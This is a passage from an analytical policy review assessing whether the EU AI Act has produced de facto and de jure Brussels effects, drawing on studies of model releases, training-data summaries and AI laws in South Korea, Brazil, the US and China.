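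The adopted Act follows neither proposal and instead sets duties for these models that are separate from the high-risk requirements. According to Nagrath, providers must prepare documentation, publish a summary of their training data, respect EU copyright law and give information to developers who build on the model. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carry "systemic risk". Their providers must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. Of the 12 developers that have probably crossed this threshold, seven are American and one is European.

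The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a later deadline.

A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the final version, released in July 2025, as a voluntary guideline, and names the French company Mistral among those reported to have committed to it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, but it must still show in some other way that it complies with the law.

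### Do developers apply the same practices everywhere?

Developers largely have to follow these duties worldwide, because the duties apply to the model rather than the interface. If a developer sells the same model in Europe and America, testing it for dangerous capabilities benefits users in both places. Developers mostly do sell the same models in both. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), also from GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports that 11% of them arrived late in the EU or were never released there, compared with 7% in the UK. The GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

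So the Act had not driven these companies out of the EU by May 2026, which meets the first condition for a de facto effect. But the study covers only the period before enforcement began, and it warns that enforcement could still create barriers.

The training-data summaries offer a more direct test, because anyone in the world can read them once a company publishes them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. This is what one would expect, because American developers have much more business to lose in Europe than Chinese developers do. According to Nagrath, American chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic there and Chinese ones 0.03%.

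Nagrath's article is otherwise weak evidence about a Brussels effect, because it covers the cost of compliance rather than whether companies follow the rules outside the EU. It also stresses fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but that ceiling applies to breaking the Act's bans. The ceiling for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3%. On Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion, the maximum fine would be about $20 billion at 7% and about $8 billion at 3%, either of which is large enough for a company to take seriously.

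### Did the EU cause it?

A company may follow a practice worldwide for reasons other than EU rules. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should write a framework for identifying and reducing severe risks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force and at least a year before the Code. The EU seems to have largely followed the companies' practice here. California has since required large developers to publish such frameworks, so they now have a reason to continue regardless of EU rules.

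The EU may still make these practices harder to abandon. A developer would have to keep a framework for Europe anyway, so it would save little by dropping it elsewhere. But this effect would be visible only if a company tried to drop its framework.

The EU's influence is easier to see where its demands are more specific. Companies publish training-data summaries in a format that the Commission designed, although California has its own disclosure law on training data. Under the Act, developers are also expected to follow EU copyright law wherever they train their models. If they do, it is partly because the Act is meant to apply to training abroad, and only partly because building one model is cheaper than building two.

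*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) gives another reason for caution, finding that the Act is mostly procedural and open-ended. It argues that the Act's influence abroad looks more like regulators learning from one another than like a Brussels effect. Companies can often meet a procedural rule with what they already do, because it requires them to have a process but lets them design much of it.

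The most optimistic evidence comes from what companies say about themselves. In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, July 2026), Hajdari writes that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. The figure comes from the data behind Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers nearly 3,000 companies. Hajdari writes that only 13% of those companies have a formal framework for governing AI, while Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* describes the 13% as publicly claiming to follow one. Of these, 53% refer to the Act, so the 47% based outside the EU amounts to roughly 100 companies, or about 3% of the sample.

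The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU, although Hajdari's opening sentence implies that a foreign headquarters exempts them. Graham Greenleaf, in Privacy Laws & Business, distinguishes this legal reach from other Brussels effects. Many of the 100 are probably complying because they have to. Others may only be warning their shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* describes American companies that list the Act as a business risk in their annual filings.

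The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* uses the same data to argue that running a separate AI governance system for each market may prove too complicated. It also concedes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by making Europe-only versions of their products.

The privacy policies of language model developers show much less influence from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that they still use the GDPR's vocabulary, while the AI Act had left "only faint traces". The only provider to mention the Act explicitly was Mistral, a European company. Privacy policies are an odd place to look for AI rules, and the research predates enforcement, but they are where the GDPR's influence on companies outside Europe has been easiest to see.

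## Which governments did the report expect to copy the Act, and have they?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU, but few have so far. South Korea has a law structured partly like the Act. Brazil has a bill that is closer to it, but the lower house of Brazil's Congress had not voted on the bill as of August 2026. China and the US federal government have largely taken different approaches.

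### How to tell copying from coincidence

A foreign law's resemblance to the AI Act does not by itself establish a de jure Brussels effect, because governments facing the same problem may arrive at the same answer independently. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this especially likely in a field as new as AI. They suggested looking at who legislated first and at the specific ways EU rules could have influenced the other legislature. Timing is the weaker evidence, because a draft can influence foreign lawmakers years before it becomes law, and a government that legislates second has not necessarily copied the first.

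In a 2012 study cited in the report's appendix, Graham Greenleaf examined 33 privacy laws from outside Europe. He looked for ten features of the EU's 1995 data protection directive that were absent from the two main earlier international texts, and found that 19 of the laws had at least seven. A feature that could only have come from one source is much better evidence of copying than a general resemblance, and the same check works for AI laws.

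### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung expected voluntary copying to matter most, where a government uses the EU's law as a blueprint because it seems to serve that government's own aims. They call this imitation if the government copies the law before anyone knows whether it works, and learning if it does so after seeing good results. A set of AI principles published in New Zealand in 2020 had already drawn explicitly on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI.

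The 1985 Product Liability Directive, on compensation for defective products, is the report's main precedent for such a blueprint. More than a dozen countries copied it, partly because it was shorter and easier to understand than American liability law and exposed companies to smaller claims. However, Asia-Pacific countries took 7 to 15 years to do so. If the AI Act spread at that pace, most of the copying would happen in the 2030s. The directive also had little visible effect in the EU itself, where the Commission counted barely a hundred court decisions under it in 15 years.

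The second channel is promotion through treaties, negotiations and international standards. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk requirements could plausibly spread this way, since European machinery safety standards had already become standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Europe's standards system is more centralised than America's, which has helped Europe prevail at the ISO. They also noted that China and the United States were putting more effort into AI standards than they had into earlier ones.

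The third channel is lobbying by companies. A multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere would like its domestic competitors to bear the same costs, so it may lobby for a similar law at home. Siegmann and Anderljung found just one clear case involving an EU rule, an environmental management scheme that led to an ISO standard in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft have called for an American law like the GDPR, without success. This channel has had little chance to work for AI, because companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements even in Europe.

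The report contradicts itself on the fourth channel, conditions attached to trade or market access. It lists trade rules among the reasons to expect copying in its executive summary, calls the channel "currently implausible" in its introduction, and reaches no firm conclusion in its fuller discussion. The GDPR shows how strong such conditions can be. Personal data can flow freely from the EU only to places whose protection the Commission judges adequate, and Japan raised its standards before it received that approval. The United States negotiated special treatment, but 4,500 companies there still publicly accepted a set of privacy principles in exchange for access to European data.

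"Implausible" goes too far, though it is understandable because the AI Act has no system of adequacy decisions. Much of the Act is product regulation, and the EU exports product rules through trade deals. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the EU's 2019 agreements with Mexico and with the South American bloc Mercosur include commitments to adopt CE marking locally.

### Predictions by place, and the record

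Siegmann and Anderljung thought the countries most likely to copy the Act were those that need their rules to be compatible with the EU's and have no large AI companies to object. They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy it, because China had earlier borrowed from EU rules on competition, chemicals, toy safety and genetically modified food. But they did not expect China to restrict the state's own use of AI. Within the United States, they thought the states were more likely to follow the EU than Congress was, since California and Virginia had already passed privacy laws resembling the GDPR.

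*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that few countries have copied the Act. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's June 2022 bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Kazakhstan and Vietnam may also have followed the EU, since both passed laws in late 2025 that sort AI systems by risk. Japan had followed the EU on product liability and privacy, but its AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes the technology and contains no penalties.

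The most detailed survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have some weight in AI policy but host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which included risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Governments can therefore address the same topics as the EU without imposing the same obligations. The survey contains little about the high-risk rules, which were the report's main subject.

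Some of this reluctance comes from the Act itself. Almada argues in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act is hard to copy because it relies on institutions specific to the EU and reflects political compromises made there. A country without Europe's network of standards bodies, product assessors and market inspectors would have to build one before the rules for high-risk AI could work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports similar worries that rules written for Europe may not suit poorer countries' enforcement capacity, economies and social norms.

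### South Korea and Brazil, provision by provision

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024. Both use the EU's basic method of placing heavier duties on sensitive uses, but they depart from it in different ways.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's law | Brazil's Senate bill |
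|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Yes, including exploiting vulnerable people | None | Yes, including exploiting vulnerabilities and autonomous weapons |
| Heavier duties for sensitive uses | Yes, for "high-risk" systems | Yes, for "high-impact" AI | Yes, for "high-risk" systems |
| Payment for copyrighted training material | Not required | Not required | Required for commercial systems |
| Status | High-risk duties start in December 2027 | In force, with no fines for at least a year | Not yet law in August 2026 |

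The Korean list of high-impact areas overlaps with the EU's list of high-risk uses. The Korean list includes public services and the assessment of school pupils, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The Korean government can add other areas that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, much as the Commission can add high-risk uses. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the law as following both the EU's Act and Colorado's.

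A member of the Korean parliament submitted a first AI bill in 2020, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, so the Commission's draft of April 2021 cannot explain why Korea began legislating. But parliament passed the final version in December 2024, after the EU had adopted its Act, and could have borrowed from it.

The EU and Korean laws both regulate AI by use and by computing power, so Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* overstates the difference when it contrasts an EU focus on uses with a Korean focus on computing power. Korea's safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The same figure appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's 2025 law, so if Korea borrowed it, it probably borrowed from the United States.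 The Korean government believes no existing model meets its criteria for these duties.

Korea's penalties seem to resemble the EU's even less. A company that fails to label AI-generated content in Korea can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The EU's maximum fine for a similar failure is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which is hundreds of times higher. The EU probably influenced the structure of Korea's law, but not how severely Korea punishes violations.

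Brazil offers better evidence of EU influence. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the lawmaker in charge of an earlier bill in the lower house named the EU's efforts as the bill's main inspiration. But that bill left most regulation to existing authorities in each sector, so the statement shows that lawmakers knew the EU draft, not that they copied much of it. The Senate's later text is closer to the EU's. It bans technologies that exploit people's vulnerabilities and sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as border control, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is the kind of distinctive feature that Greenleaf looked for.

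Brazil also added provisions of its own. The bill covers autonomous weapons, whereas the EU's Act excludes military AI, and it would make developers pay for copyrighted works used to train commercial systems. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* calls the payment requirement stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States.

Brazil's AI bill is not yet law. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, reports that the lower house planned to vote on the bill on 27 May 2026 and then repeatedly postponed the vote. Brazil's medical council and telecommunications regulator have written AI rules for their own sectors. If that continues, Brazil may end up with the sectoral system that its earlier bill proposed.

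### Washington and Beijing

Siegmann and Anderljung were right that US states would regulate AI before Congress did. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its effective date. The "high-risk" label and the uses covered are similar to those in the EU Act, though Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination.

California's 2025 law on frontier models draws less on the EU's Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, the California law's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms with no direct counterpart in the Act. Developers had also published safety frameworks before either law required them.

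Siegmann and Anderljung thought that once states had EU-like laws, companies might press Congress for a national version, as they did with American environmental rules, but this has not happened. In 2025 Congress instead considered stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for a decade. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reports that the Senate removed that proposal by 99 votes to 1, but federal policy continued to favour light regulation.

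China had started to diverge from the EU before the report came out. In March 2022 it adopted rules for recommendation algorithms, including a right for users to switch recommendations off. It has since added rules on deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, and its labelling duties began in September 2025, almost a year before the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that such early moves left less room for EU influence. Their broader claim that China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act has little support so far, since the law in either country that most clearly resembles it is Colorado's.

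The report also predicted that EU rules would spread more than American or Chinese ones. It considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not have stricter rules to export. It thought a "Beijing effect" would be hard to achieve through companies because they often already make separate products for China, though Chinese exports could carry some rules abroad and governments with similar political aims might copy others. The prediction looks right for formal legislation, although the American 10²⁶ threshold is a small exception.

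But CEPA uses "Washington effect" to mean American deregulation making Europe loosen its own rules, which the forecast did not consider. CEPA describes European leaders calling for a pause in the Act because they feared falling behind. The EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but it had a reason to do so regardless of Washington, because the technical standards were missing. American pressure probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

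### A global standard for responsible AI?

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's most important effect might be to make its high-risk requirements the "gold standard" for responsible AI. Governments disagree about which systems are risky, but they all have to decide what the makers of risky systems should do. The EU's detailed requirements would be convenient to copy, and requirements that conflicted with them would hinder trade.

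The EU has been slow to define good practice in AI, so the field's most usable definitions come from elsewhere. Companies can already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that following either one does not establish compliance with the Act. Only European harmonised standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and only once the EU has adopted them.

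In an analysis for Brookings, Engler expected foreign manufacturers to influence even those European standards, and foreign governments to do so too, for instance through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. This counts against Bradford's version of the effect more than against the wider one that Siegmann and Anderljung use. But it makes even the wider effect harder to detect, because a standard that American and Japanese firms helped to write may spread for reasons that have little to do with the EU.

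### What the postponement does to the blueprint

Because the EU moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027, other governments cannot learn from their results until about 2028. Until then, one of the two reasons to copy the duties is missing, and governments can only imitate them without evidence of how they work. The delay also reduces the EU's lead. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI have applied since January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's equivalent, so legislatures will be able to see such a law in operation there first. The Korean government said, however, that no domestic service yet fell within its duties.

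The delay could give other governments a version of the Act that is easier to apply, if the EU uses the time to finish its standards. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats regulatory quality as a precondition for becoming a model for others, and the product liability precedent suggests that clarity can matter more than speed.

### Would copying be a success?

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, accept that parts of the Act may spread but argue that this could defeat the EU's purpose. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mostly on its power to regulate the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which measures a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This method works for faulty machines but works badly for harms to privacy or equality that are hard to quantify or that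 build up from many small intrusions. A country that copied the Act could therefore import the EU's procedures without protecting the values behind them, even though the EU's legal constraints would not apply to it.

Almada and Radu's main example is the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, which was then negotiating a treaty on AI. The EU's negotiators were to push for a text compatible with the Act, and they feared this would weaken a treaty that could have made up for the Act's gaps. The treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 did not copy the Act. It consists mostly of general principles, with no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessments.

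The criticism of product safety law is persuasive, but the predicted harm depends on other countries copying the Act uncritically, and few have copied it at all. Brazil has followed it most closely, and its bill proposes individual rights that go beyond product safety. The adopted Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, which a pure product safety law would not. The danger is greater for countries with little technical expertise, which Almada and Radu think might leave the hard regulatory questions to the EU.

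### Export or mutual learning?

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum proposes describing the process through Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance" instead. In this theory, several governments share a problem but don't know what works, so each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. On this view, the EU is one participant among many and takes ideas as well as supplying them.

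The definition of AI fits this account well. In *The EU AI Act*, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) expected that the EU's definition could become a reference point for other countries. Almada and Radu note that the EU instead dropped its original list of AI techniques to align the Act with international definitions, notably that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the OECD's AI principles had earlier drawn on the EU's ethics guidelines, so influence ran in both directions. Korea's mix of European categories and an American threshold also looks like selective copying.

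Experimentalism is hard to prove wrong because it allows governments either to converge on what works or to stay different where their circumstances differ, which covers most possible outcomes. It also assumes more cooperation than there has been. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a summit declaration on AI that China and every EU member supported, and much of the argument since then has been about competitiveness rather than which rules work. Crum treats the Brussels effect and experimentalism as points on a spectrum, and the voluntary copying that Siegmann and Anderljung expected already includes learning from results. The two theories differ mainly on whether the EU mostly teaches other governments, and on AI legislation the EU has so far borrowed more than Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast allowed for.
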